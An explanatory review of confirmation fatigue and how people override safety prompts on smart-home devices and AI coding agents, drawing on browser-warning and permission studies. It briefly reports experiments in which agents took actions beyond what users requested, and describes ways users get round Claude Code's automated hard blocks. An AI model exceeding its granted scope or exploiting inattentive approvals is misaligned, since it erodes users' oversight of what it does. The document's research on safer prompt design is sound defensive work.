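# Confirmation fatigue and user override of safety prompts on connected devices

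## Confirmations, safeguards and the ways people override them

Confirmation fatigue, which writers on AI usually call approval fatigue, means approving prompts with little or no scrutiny because there have been so many. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) reviewed laboratory and field studies in which people routinely clicked through these notices and warnings on computers and phones. People also switch off safety features that get in their way, such as the PIN on a lock or the timer on an oven. Both behaviours matter for connected devices (locks, thermostats, ovens, valves and alarms that take commands over a network), where a careless approval has a physical result. They matter more now that AI systems can issue the commands. Users of Home Assistant, an open-source smart-home platform, can connect ChatGPT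 or Claude to it. The AI can then control their devices and read the home's current state, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page.

### One day, forty prompts

In a hypothetical home, an AI system runs the lights, blinds, heating, oven and front door. Before breakfast it raises the heating by two degrees and dims the hall light. It lowers the heating when the house empties, and at five it preheats the oven while the resident is on her way back. A prompt could appear before any of these actions, such as "Set heating to 20 degrees? Approve / Refuse."

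If a system asks before every action, the number of prompts grows faster than the number of requests, because one request can trigger several actions. In May 2026, Droid Life published a Google changelog with an example of one spoken sentence that lowers the blinds, dims the lights, sets a timer and starts a podcast. That sentence would produce four prompts, and ten like it would produce forty. Users often don't name the action at all. Shivam's *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* gives the example of telling Amazon's assistant Alexa+ that a room is too hot. Alexa+ may respond by turning on the air conditioner, so a prompt would ask the user to confirm a command they never gave.

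At six, a text message arrives from someone who claims to be a courier at the front door. The system prepares to unlock the door and asks the user to confirm. This is the fortieth prompt of the day. She approved the other thirty-nine, and nothing bad followed. Her phone buzzes the same way it did for the hall light, and the two buttons are in the same place. This example assumes a platform that lets outside agents unlock doors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that Google, which began letting such agents into Google Home in September 2026, blocks them from doing so.

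A user who is asked to confirm a harmful action will probably approve it. The best indication comes from programmers tested in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, which is a catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a person refuses when asked to confirm them) of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

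Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people might pay more attention to a prompt about their front door than to one about a line of code. Even so, it would be optimistic to design a home assuming that people will read the fortieth prompt as carefully as the first.

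### What the terms mean

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by issuing commands to software or devices on a user's behalf. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines it a little more narrowly, as a system that combines a large language model with other components to call and run external tools. In the home, these tools include devices such as locks and thermostats.

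A *confirmation prompt* is a question that holds an action back until a person approves or refuses it. A message that the heating has gone up is only a notice, because the device did not wait for approval. A *safeguard* is any feature meant to prevent harm, such as a PIN, an automatic shutoff, an alarm, or an interlock that stops a machine while its door is open. A confirmation prompt is also a safeguard when it comes before a risky action.

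An *override* is any act that defeats a safeguard. The term does not imply blame, and some overrides are sensible. If the resident reads the question about the door, knows the courier and approves, she has used the safeguard as its designer intended, so her approval is not an override.

*Standing permission* is a rule, such as "always allow" or "don't ask again", that approves future actions in advance. Many systems offer fixed choices like those in phone apps. Michael and Roesner list these as "Always", "Once" and "Never", of which only "Always" grants standing permission.

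A *confirmation tier* is a class of actions that share one rule: run freely, run with notice, ask first, or refuse. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) ranks home actions by risk, from ordinary queries through lighting and air conditioning, then camera analysis, then door locks, up to high-risk alerts, and proposes stronger confirmation for riskier actions. Ranking by device is simple, but it puts a one-degree change and a heating shutdown on a freezing night in the same class. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. Rules that forbid actions come first, then rules that allow them, and a person decides whatever neither set covers. Unlocking a door is harder to classify this way than dimming a light, because the resident can lock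 the door again but cannot undo what happened while it was open.

### Four forms of override

| Form | What the resident does | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approving unread | Taps "approve" on the fortieth prompt without reading it | One action goes through; the next prompt still appears |
| Granting standing permission | Taps "always allow" for the front door | Every later unlocking runs without a question |
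| Weakening a setting | Lengthens the oven's automatic shutoff from two hours to twelve | The shutoff still works, ten hours later than before |
| Disabling the safeguard | Turns off the PIN for unlocking | A command to unlock takes effect with no PIN |

Approving a prompt without reading it does the least lasting damage and is the hardest to detect, because the log records "approved" whether or not the user read the prompt.

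A standing permission at least leaves an entry in the settings, but that entry can cover more than the user intended. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "always allow" as a choice that reduces fatigue while silently widening what the system trusts. In Claude Code, for example, some users permit every command that starts the Python interpreter. Because a Python script can do almost anything, Anthropic treats such a rule as practically equal to permission for every command, although it appears to cover only one program. A household equivalent would be "always allow the evening routine", granted when the routine controlled lights and blinds and still in force after someone adds the back door.

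One experiment suggests that approving individual prompts can be a bigger problem than standing permission, at least for people who write their own rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for kinds of action such as spending or deleting. In that group, 148 of the excessive actions went through, 15 automatically under an "allow" rule and 133 after the participant approved a prompt. This is partly because participants rarely used "allow". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant deciding again at each prompt. The counts do not show how many of the 133 approvals were given without reading the prompt,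 and some participants may have read it and wanted the action.

A weakened setting is easy to miss in an inspection, because someone who checks whether the oven's automatic shutoff is on will find that it still is.

Manufacturers sometimes let users turn off a safeguard. In *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions*, Google told developers to add a second verification step to any action that can leave a device unprotected, such as unlocking a door. The policy, as quoted by 9to5Google, also let developers offer users a way to opt out of that step, after showing them a warning that Google had written. Users who opt out may not be asked about the lock again.

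### Three causes that look alike

A log may show that someone approved an unlock request in under a second, or that someone removed a PIN requirement in March, but it does not record why. The resident may have stopped noticing the prompt, decided it was not worth her time, or needed to do something the safeguard blocked.

**Habituation** is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. The review *Habituation to pain* uses the definition from Rankin and colleagues (2009), which excludes declines caused by sensory or muscle fatigue. "Fatigue" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what happens to the resident. A tired person responds less to everything, whereas someone habituated to one signal can still respond fully to a new one. According to another review, *Learning in Plants*, habituation typically develops faster when the stimulus is weak and repeated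 at short intervals, spreads to similar stimuli, and fades when the stimulus is absent for a long time. Forty faint buzzes in a day fit these conditions well. The spread to similar stimuli makes the front door vulnerable, because thirty-nine prompts about lamps and blinds have weakened the resident's response to a door prompt that looks just like them.

Designers can reduce confirmation fatigue by showing fewer prompts, spacing them out, and giving the rare serious one a distinct look and sound. Users will get used to that prompt too if they see it often, so a red prompt for doors stands out only while it is uncommon. Telling users to pay attention is unlikely to do much, because they did not consciously choose to ignore the prompts.

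**A reasoned judgment** that the prompt is not worth the time can produce the same quick tap. If the worst result of a wrong approval is a dark hallway, reading the prompt takes more effort than it saves, and the user is right to skip it. Korka and colleagues cite an experiment by Redmiles and colleagues in which participants made security decisions with the costs and benefits spelled out, and between 48% and 56% of the decisions were rational. Inattention and error still account for a good deal, but not every ignored warning is a lapse.

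Programmers give similar reasons when researchers ask them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work with coding agents and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Three interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. In the survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. Another interviewee objected that prompts cancel out the speed he uses an agent for: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

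Skipping a prompt is also reasonable when reading it would not help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval and accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so a user asked to approve a routine-looking setup script could not tell from the prompt what the script would do. A smart-home prompt that read "Run scene 4?" would have the same defect.

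For this reason, a louder or brighter prompt won't help. The designer should remove the prompt where the resident judges the risk correctly. If she underestimates the oven's risk, the prompt has to give her the fact that would change her mind. Korka and colleagues report a rule from Microsoft's usable security team that covers both cases: designers should interrupt people only when their involvement is necessary and they can realistically make a better-informed choice.

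**People override safeguards that block something they need to do**, even when they read every word of the prompt. Suppose a woman's father is standing outside in the rain, she is two hundred kilometres away, and the platform will not let the agent unlock the door. This is a *hard block*, a refusal that the person cannot lift from within the prompt. Claude Code has hard blocks on actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. Anthropic explains that a user with a legitimate reason must either run the command personally or leave the mode in which the automated check operates. Running the command personally bypasses the check for that command only, while leaving the mode removes it from everything else the agent does until the user switches back. The same happens at home when a resident who wants one exception turns off the whole feature and forgets about it.

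Her father needs an authorized exception that covers only what he is trying to do. Fewer or clearer prompts would not help him. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* mentions such a mechanism in a system named HearthNet, where an agent can act only under an authorization that expires, and the system rejects any command that arrives late. A permission to open the front door once in the next ten minutes would let him in without changing the rule.

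The causes of override do not match its forms one to one, though some pairings are more likely than others. Habituation explains unread approvals well but disabled PINs poorly, because anyone who makes the effort to find the right menu probably has a reason. "Don't ask again" falls between the two, since the button is often inside the prompt, where people can tap it without paying attention.

The fall in Anthropic's catch rate from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but it could also reflect inference. Fifty harmless prompts are evidence that the next one will be harmless, and a tester may read less for that reason, though doing so is dangerous. Either process could also explain why 33.6% of respondents told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher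 privileges, which suggests that many people still weigh risk to some extent despite the repetition, if their self-reports are accurate.

A designer can find out why people override a safeguard by changing one thing at a time. If people refuse harmful actions more often after a week without prompts, or when the prompt takes an unfamiliar form, habituation was a cause. If they pay more attention once they learn that the stakes are higher, they had been judging how much attention the prompt deserved. If they stop overriding the safeguard once they have another way to do the job, the safeguard had been keeping them from doing it.

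Different kinds of evidence answer different questions about why people override safety prompts, how often they do it and what happens afterward. Experiments can show causes, because the experimenter varies one condition, such as the number of earlier prompts, and compares the results. Field data show how often people approve prompts or override them. Users of Claude Code, for example, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but that figure doesn't show how many they should have refused. Interviews show people's reasons, to the extent that they know them and are willing to admit them. Accident and court records show consequences, but mostly for overrides that ended badly.

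## Laboratory experiments on habituation to warnings

Anthropic could not tell from its refusal counts whether its testers had become habituated or had merely come to expect harmless prompts. Laboratory researchers can come closer to telling, because they can record eye movements and brain responses as well as clicks. Most of their experiments used security warnings on computers and phones, but these are much like the unlock requests a resident receives. Both interrupt someone who is busy and has to notice that this message differs from the last.

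### How researchers measure habituation

Early studies inferred habituation from behaviour. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) studied warnings about phishing, in which a fraudulent message leads people to a counterfeit website. Such warnings can be passive, appearing next to the page while the user carries on, or active, blocking the page until the user chooses. A confirmation prompt is always active, but users can answer it without reading it. Korka and colleagues report that participants in the phishing study who recognized a warning from a site they trusted were significantly less likely to read a similar one on another site, and so less likely to heed it. This is only a correlation, and people who recognized the warning may have been less careful to begin with.

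Sunshine and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, studied the warnings that browsers show when they cannot verify a website's identity. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that participants remembered their responses to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk had changed. This could be habituation or a way of saving effort. A resident who approved the cleaner's unlock request in the afternoon might give the same answer to a request at midnight.

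Researchers can measure habituation more directly with brain imaging and eye tracking. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. When people see a picture again, the brain areas that process it respond less, which neuroscientists call repetition suppression. Eye trackers count fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. People fixate less often on pictures they have seen before, usually without being aware of it. Some researchers also record how fast people move the mouse across a warning.

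Researchers also measure adherence, the share of warnings at which people take the safer option, because the measures above don't show what people decide. A user may barely glance at a familiar warning and still refuse because she decided to long ago. If researchers count only warnings that people should heed, adherence equals the catch rate.

### Warnings that change their appearance

Attention to warnings falls quickly with repetition. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing areas after only the second exposure to a warning, and further drops with later exposures, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). Korka and colleagues add that the decline was greater for security warnings than for ordinary software screens. Anderson's team also designed a polymorphic warning,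 which changes its appearance each time it is shown. People habituated to it substantially less in both an fMRI experiment and a mouse-tracking experiment.

A single session cannot show whether attention returns after a rest, so Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 and tracked their eyes at the same time each day for five consecutive days. Each participant saw 260 images a day for three seconds each. Twenty warnings looked the same all four times they appeared each day. Another twenty appeared in four versions: with a symbol, with a red background, with a jiggle and with a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and some of these were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

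The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number by about 0.25, or roughly 0.75 over the day's four showings. Participants regained 0.37 of a fixation overnight, about half of what they had lost. Attention to the polymorphic warnings fell more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

The sample of 15 people was small. The researchers had calculated from a pilot study that four would be enough to detect the effect of repetition, because that effect is so large. The calculation does not cover subtler comparisons, such as whether recovery weakens over the week. The eye-tracking data suggested that it did, but the scans did not. Participants also only rated how severe each warning seemed while lying in a scanner, and had no decisions to make in response.

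Vance and colleagues ran their second experiment on participants' own phones for three weeks. They recruited 134 students and analysed data from the 102 who took part on at least seven days. Each weekday, participants picked three of ten apps from an app store, then installed and ranked them. The researchers ran the store but claimed to have no connection with it. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. In more than a third of cases, the list included a risky one, such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to a credit card. The researchers told participants not to install such apps and required everyone to pass a quiz on which permissions were risky.

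At first, participants refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, while the group whose warning kept changing refused 76%. Participants understood the rule and saw fewer than five warnings a day, so residents can stop paying attention to prompts at home even when they get far fewer than forty a day. Rest helped here too, with the odds of refusing a risky app about twice as high after a break of a day or more, although the margin of error is wide.

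The decline may have causes other than habituation. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have concluded the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app. Refusing an app also meant having to look for another, and by the third week some participants may just have wanted to finish. Both explanations apply equally to the two groups, so they could account for much of the shared decline, but they do not easily explain the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups.

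The 21 points are good evidence for varying the look of a prompt, but the method has drawbacks. Vance and colleagues needed 16 versions, rotated a few at a time, and adherence still fell by 11 points. A prompt with no fixed look might also be easier to counterfeit, since the resident would have no familiar appearance to compare it with. The experiment did not test this because it included no counterfeits.

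### Designs that force attention to the key field

Another approach is to keep the prompt's appearance the same but make the user engage with its most important line. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) calls this line the salient field and the techniques that draw people to it attractors. In a prompt to unlock a door, the salient field might be the name of the person who wants to come in.

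Their simplest attractor printed the field in yellow on black, following the American standard for physical warning signs. Five others held back the risky button for a while:

- *Animated Connector* spread a yellow highlight from the button's text to the field over two seconds.
- *Progressive Reveal* hid the field and brought its letters back over four seconds.
- *Swipe* required the user to move the mouse across the field.
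- *Type* required her to retype its contents, with pasting disabled.
- *Request* opened a small window that asked her to look at the field.

The safe choice always worked immediately. This would suit a front door, where a resident should be able to refuse without any effort.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues first tested the attractors on people who saw only one warning. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to review three games on outside websites. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which asked participants to install a browser plugin. For some participants, the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft" instead of "Microsoft". The researchers' preferred attractors reduced the share of participants who chose the less safe option by up to half. The effects were similar in size in a second experiment, which used smaller samples and replaced the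 publisher's name with a list of permissions.

Their third experiment added repetition. As Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Replication*, participants had a limited time to answer "yes" to as many pop-up windows as they could, while the salient field showed only a useless running count. The field then changed to tell them to choose "no", which would end the task early. Participants who had dealt with the blocking attractors were two to three times as likely to notice this the first time as those with a plain window. Changes of colour and contrast alone did no better than the plain window. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* reports that 14% of users noticed the change immediately. Even at three times that share, most people would still answer "yes" when told to choose "no".

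In *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), the same group showed participants the window once, three times, twenty times or for 150 seconds before the message changed. According to Vance and colleagues, more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed the change to a third. Swipe and Type held up much better than the other attractors. The researchers recommended Swipe because typing took a long time and people got faster at swiping but not at typing.

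The growing speed is convenient, but it may also be the start of a habit of swiping without reading. A resident who swipes across a name every day for a year gets far more practice than someone who clears pop-ups for 150 seconds. Typing the name would be tolerable for a monthly request, but someone with her arms full of shopping would soon look for a way to turn the requirement off.

### What participants had to lose

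People who feel safe in an experiment may ignore warnings that they would take seriously at home. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite a banking experiment by Schechter and colleagues (2007) in which participants saw increasingly alarming signs of danger. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues later repeated the *Crying Wolf* study and found that many participants who ignored the warning said they did so because they were in a laboratory.

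To reduce participants' trust in the experimenter, Bravo-Lillo's team used a fake games site and stated under each link that their university took no responsibility for its content. This deception may not remove that trust entirely, because participants still reached the site through a university's task.

Busse and colleagues repeated part of the 2014 experiment with its original software, then ran an extended version with money at stake. They report 1,236 participants in their online study. In the extended version, people earned a small bonus for clicking through a harmless warning and lost everything they had accumulated if they clicked through a genuine one, although everyone received the full amount in the end. The prospect of a loss significantly reduced the number of wrong answers, and larger bonuses had a larger effect. A first loss also made people slightly more careful, at least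 for a while.

Participants habituated to the prompts in both versions, and swiping helped in both. They adjusted their attention to what they stood to lose, but this did not prevent habituation. The result therefore supports two of the explanations for careless approval, that people habituate to repeated prompts and that they judge whether a prompt is worth reading.

Hypothetical risk probably makes people in experiments look more careless than they are. However, Busse's participants had nothing to do except answer warnings, which makes people look more careful than they are when they answer warnings while cooking or driving. These errors may not cancel out, so the percentages are a poor guide to behavior at home. Logs from real browsers are a better source for how often people click through warnings. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between a warning that requires a swipe and a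 plain window, are more likely to carry over because both groups faced the same artificial conditions.

### Doorbell alerts and unlock requests

Generalization is the spread of habituation from one stimulus to similar ones. It could leave a resident habituated to unlock requests before ever receiving one. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested for generalization with 600 people on Mechanical Turk, who sorted web images of Batman into photographs and drawings. After each image, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Half of the participants saw one of four browser warnings in place of the first notification. The other half saw one in place of the fifteenth, after dismissing 14 notifications.

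Two of the warnings looked much like the score notification, and two looked different. The table gives the approximate share of people who clicked through, converted from the odds that Vance and colleagues report.

| Warning | Looks like the notification? | Shown after the first image | Shown after the fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site asks for the user's location | Yes, closely | 25% | 46% |
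| A site asks to install a browser extension | Yes, fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet that contains macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Tiredness does not seem to explain the increase. A fifth group of participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they dismissed it no faster after fifteen images than after one. The researchers concede that participants may still have learned where to click or become absorbed in the task.

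The evidence that appearance made the difference is weaker than the table suggests. Each percentage is based on only about 60 people, and the increase for the extension warning is significant only in a one-sided test. The warnings also differed in subject, and people may be warier of saving a program than of sharing their location, however many notifications they have dismissed. The reaction times also fit an effect of appearance less neatly. Participants answered the program-file warning significantly faster when it came late, at the usual 5% level (p = 0.021), yet Vance and colleagues count it as unchanged.

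The same team later ran two field experiments and another fMRI experiment. In the resulting paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) again find that habituation generalizes, and that designers can reduce this by giving warnings a different appearance or mode of interaction. They argue that because the process is unconscious, it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification when they think about it.

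On a phone, a doorbell alert and an unlock request can be almost identical, with the same banner, vibration and door name. A resident dismisses most doorbell alerts because their causes are trivial. If habituation spreads on her phone as it did in the browser, each dismissal makes her slightly less likely to read the next unlock request. Notifications from other apps would add to the effect. An analysis of 40,191 Android users, cited in the 2019 paper, found an average of 26 notifications a day. Limiting unlock requests to one a week would therefore not solve the problem if they still looked like other notifications.

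An unlock request should look and sound different from a doorbell alert, and it should also require a different action from the resident. It could fill the screen, with a "Refuse" button that works immediately and an "Unlock" button that works only after the resident swipes across the visitor's name. These experiments do not show how well that would work, because none of them tested two kinds of alert about the same door. Habituation to doorbell alerts might carry over to unlock requests because both concern the door, even if they look nothing alike.

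Anyone who read the name "Miicr0s0ft" could recognize the fraud. A name like "Courier" would not reveal it, so the field the user swipes across should also show that the request came in a text message from an unknown number.

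## Field measurements of browser warnings and permission dialogs

Browser makers can observe how people respond to warnings when their own computers are at risk. Chrome and Firefox collect usage statistics, called telemetry, from users who agree to share them. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used this telemetry to count 25,405,944 warnings, most of them in May and June 2013. Each warning interrupted the user, who could then go back or continue. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which users continued, so a higher rate means lower adherence.

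| Warning | Click-through, Firefox | Click-through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a counterfeit | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate: the browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back in five of the six cases, which is the main evidence against the view that people ignore all warnings. Laboratory studies of a slightly older Firefox certificate warning found click-through rates of 55% to 80%. Akhawe and Felt attribute these rates partly to the laboratory setting.

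Firefox's 33.0% is the least reliable figure in the table because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all seen by people testing pre-release versions. Chrome's 70.2% comes from more than 16 million warnings.

### Accurate warnings and doubtful ones

Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains, and false alarms from that list were rare enough to ignore. Almost everyone who clicked through was therefore making a mistake. The catch rate for these warnings was somewhere between 77% and 93%, far above that of Anthropic's testers. The two situations differ too much to compare directly, but a warning that fills the page and is nearly always right can evidently stop most people.

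Certificate warnings are much less reliable. An intercepted connection or a badly configured website can trigger them, and the browser usually cannot distinguish the two. Users clicked through these warnings far more often in both browsers.

Trust in the site also seems to matter. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's barely changed. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from an address listed as malicious, Chrome blocked the whole page with a warning, but Firefox blocked only the advertisement and showed no warning. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users did not believe warnings about sites they knew. A resident may be just as sceptical of a warning about an unlock request that appears to come from her sister.

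There are signs of fatigue too. Of the users who continued past a Chrome certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users also continued faster and more often past the most common certificate error, an issuer the browser doesn't recognise, than past other certificate errors. They continued past 81.8% of these warnings, compared with 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. Repetition could explain this, but so could surprise at an expired certificate, since the site has usually worked before.

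### Why Chrome and Firefox differed

The click-through rate for Chrome's certificate warning was 37 percentage points higher than for Firefox's. Chrome's warning took one click to pass and Firefox's took three, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this explained the gap, because Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's and still had the higher click-through rate.

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, tested the effect of design directly by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. The click-through rate fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The copy required two clicks, but 98% of the people who made the first also made the second, so the extra click stopped almost nobody. A drawing of a policeman did not help either. Firefox's own warning had a further step that the copy lacked, a dialog with technical details, where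 about 15% of users turned back. After adding an estimate for that dialog, the team concluded that design explained between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

Part of the remaining difference between the browsers comes from which warnings were counted. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate errors on certain sites that hold important private data, such as PayPal, and Akhawe and Felt excluded those warnings. The exclusion accounts for up to 15 percentage points if Chrome users would always have turned back at those warnings. Some would surely have continued, so 15 points is an upper limit.

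Firefox also stored a user's decision to proceed by default and did not warn again about the same certificate on that site, whereas Chrome warned on every visit. Akhawe and Felt illustrate the effect on click-through rates with a hypothetical user who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. Her behavior is the same in both browsers, but she clicks through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome.

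Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to override a warning and measured the effect. They also measured the "regret rate", which is how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when it reappeared. This measure is rough, since someone may turn back for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call.

| Chrome remembers the decision | Adherence | Regret |
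|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarts | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

The experiment covered 1,614,542 warnings. Weinberger and Felt were willing to accept up to five extra points of regret, and storing a user's decision for one week gave the highest adherence within that limit. Chrome adopted the one-week period in September 2015. They also had Chrome delete the decision the next time it received a valid certificate for the site, so that a mistake made on a café's network would not still apply when the user got home.

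Adherence rises partly because a browser that remembers a user's decision for longer shows fewer repeat warnings that she would have clicked through anyway, and she is more likely to heed the warnings that remain. Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer false alarms will also make people take warnings more seriously over time, but their figures cannot separate the two effects. If a home platform remembered "let the cleaner in" for a week, its refusal rate would rise in the same way, even if nobody read the prompts more carefully.

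Few respondents to Weinberger and Felt's survey knew how long Chrome stores a user's decision to override a warning. 49% of Australians and 60% of Americans chose "I don't know". Residents are unlikely to keep track of when a permission expires unless the platform shows them.

### Safer choices without better understanding

Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning in 2014 to help users understand the danger and, if that failed, to get them to turn back anyway. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues measured these two outcomes separately in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015).

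To measure comprehension, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys, each illustrated with a mock warning. One question asked what might happen if the person ignored the error while checking email. The choices were that a hacker might read the email, which is correct, or that the computer might get malware. The correct answer was chosen by 37.7% of people who saw the old text and 49.2% of those who saw the new, simpler text, which is still no better than chance. Another question asked what a hacker could see if the person ignored the error on a bank's website. Most people chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer, and the wording of the warning made no significant difference to their answers.

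Respondents did better at judging when a warning was likely to be real. They rated an attack as more likely when they were paying bills online than when they were watching films, which makes sense because a bank is less likely to have misconfigured its site.

To measure behaviour, the team showed different versions of the warning to users of pre-release Chrome. The new text raised adherence only from 30.9% to 32.1% in the old layout, but to 58.3% in a new layout. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". When Google released this version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably was not the main cause of the increase.

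Users thus became much more likely to turn back, but did not understand much better why they should. That is a good result when the safe choice does little harm. Leaving a website is usually harmless, but refusing to unlock a door may leave a child outside. The same layout on an unlock request would probably make users refuse both strangers and relatives more often, because it pushes people toward one button whatever the facts. Felt and her colleagues also worried that some users would miss the hidden link and switch browsers. They found no such complaints in Chrome's help centre, though people who had switched might not have complained there.

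### When a click-through is the right answer

Telemetry can show that a user continued past a warning, but not whether that was the right decision. Felt's talk slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, list harmless causes of certificate errors, including a wrongly set computer clock, antivirus software, and the login page of a public Wi-Fi network. Someone who recognises a hotel's Wi-Fi login page and continues has made a sound decision, but the log still records it as a click-through.

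The click-through rate alone does not measure how well users distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Suppose that one certificate warning in a thousand reflects a real attack. A user who stops only at that warning has a click-through rate of 99.9% and avoids every attack, while a user who continues only at that warning has a rate of 0.1% and avoids none. Real users lie between these extremes.

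People may also heed a warning without understanding it. In *I'm trying not to get hacked*, Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) observed seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities responding to security and privacy notifications. When they were unsure what a button would do, some hesitated, avoided it or looked for help. Telemetry would count some of that avoidance as adherence to the warning.

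Technical knowledge does not reliably make people more likely to heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that Firefox users on Linux, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Firefox users on Windows. Linux offers no extra protection against a counterfeit website, so overconfidence may explain the difference. In Chrome, however, Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through a malware warning. Even so, the person who set up a smart home may not be the household member who approves its prompts most carefully.

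*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, by Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018), surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings, to learn why they heeded or ignored them. Users had many reasons, which depended on the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that further progress would require correcting a range of smaller misunderstandings.

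This evidence suggests that habituation is not the whole problem, at least for warnings that most people see about once a month or less. It is weaker evidence about prompts that appear forty times a day. People also report their own habituation poorly, because someone who has stopped noticing a warning will still give a reason when asked for one in a survey.

### Permission requests on phones

Unlike a warning, a permission dialog usually appears when the user has just asked for something, and she has to grant the permission to get it. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents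 answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

People may have learned to accept consent dialogs from years of accepting licence agreements. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, varied a consent dialog shown to some 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more it resembled a licence agreement, the more people accepted. Polite wording and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary lowered the rate of consent. These users had installed the software to protect their privacy, so one might have expected them to read more carefully than most.

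Splitting up a permission request can help. Korka and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people granted fewer permissions when each type of data had its own checkbox. An agent requesting permission to run an evening routine could likewise list the back door separately from the lamps, though each extra checkbox gives the user more to read.

Timing matters as much as layout, because people judge a request by what they are doing when it arises. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used a protected resource such as location. In interviews afterwards, at least 80% said they would have blocked at least one request, and participants wanted to block more than a third of requests overall. The phones logged 27 million data points, so asking about every request would have been impractical.

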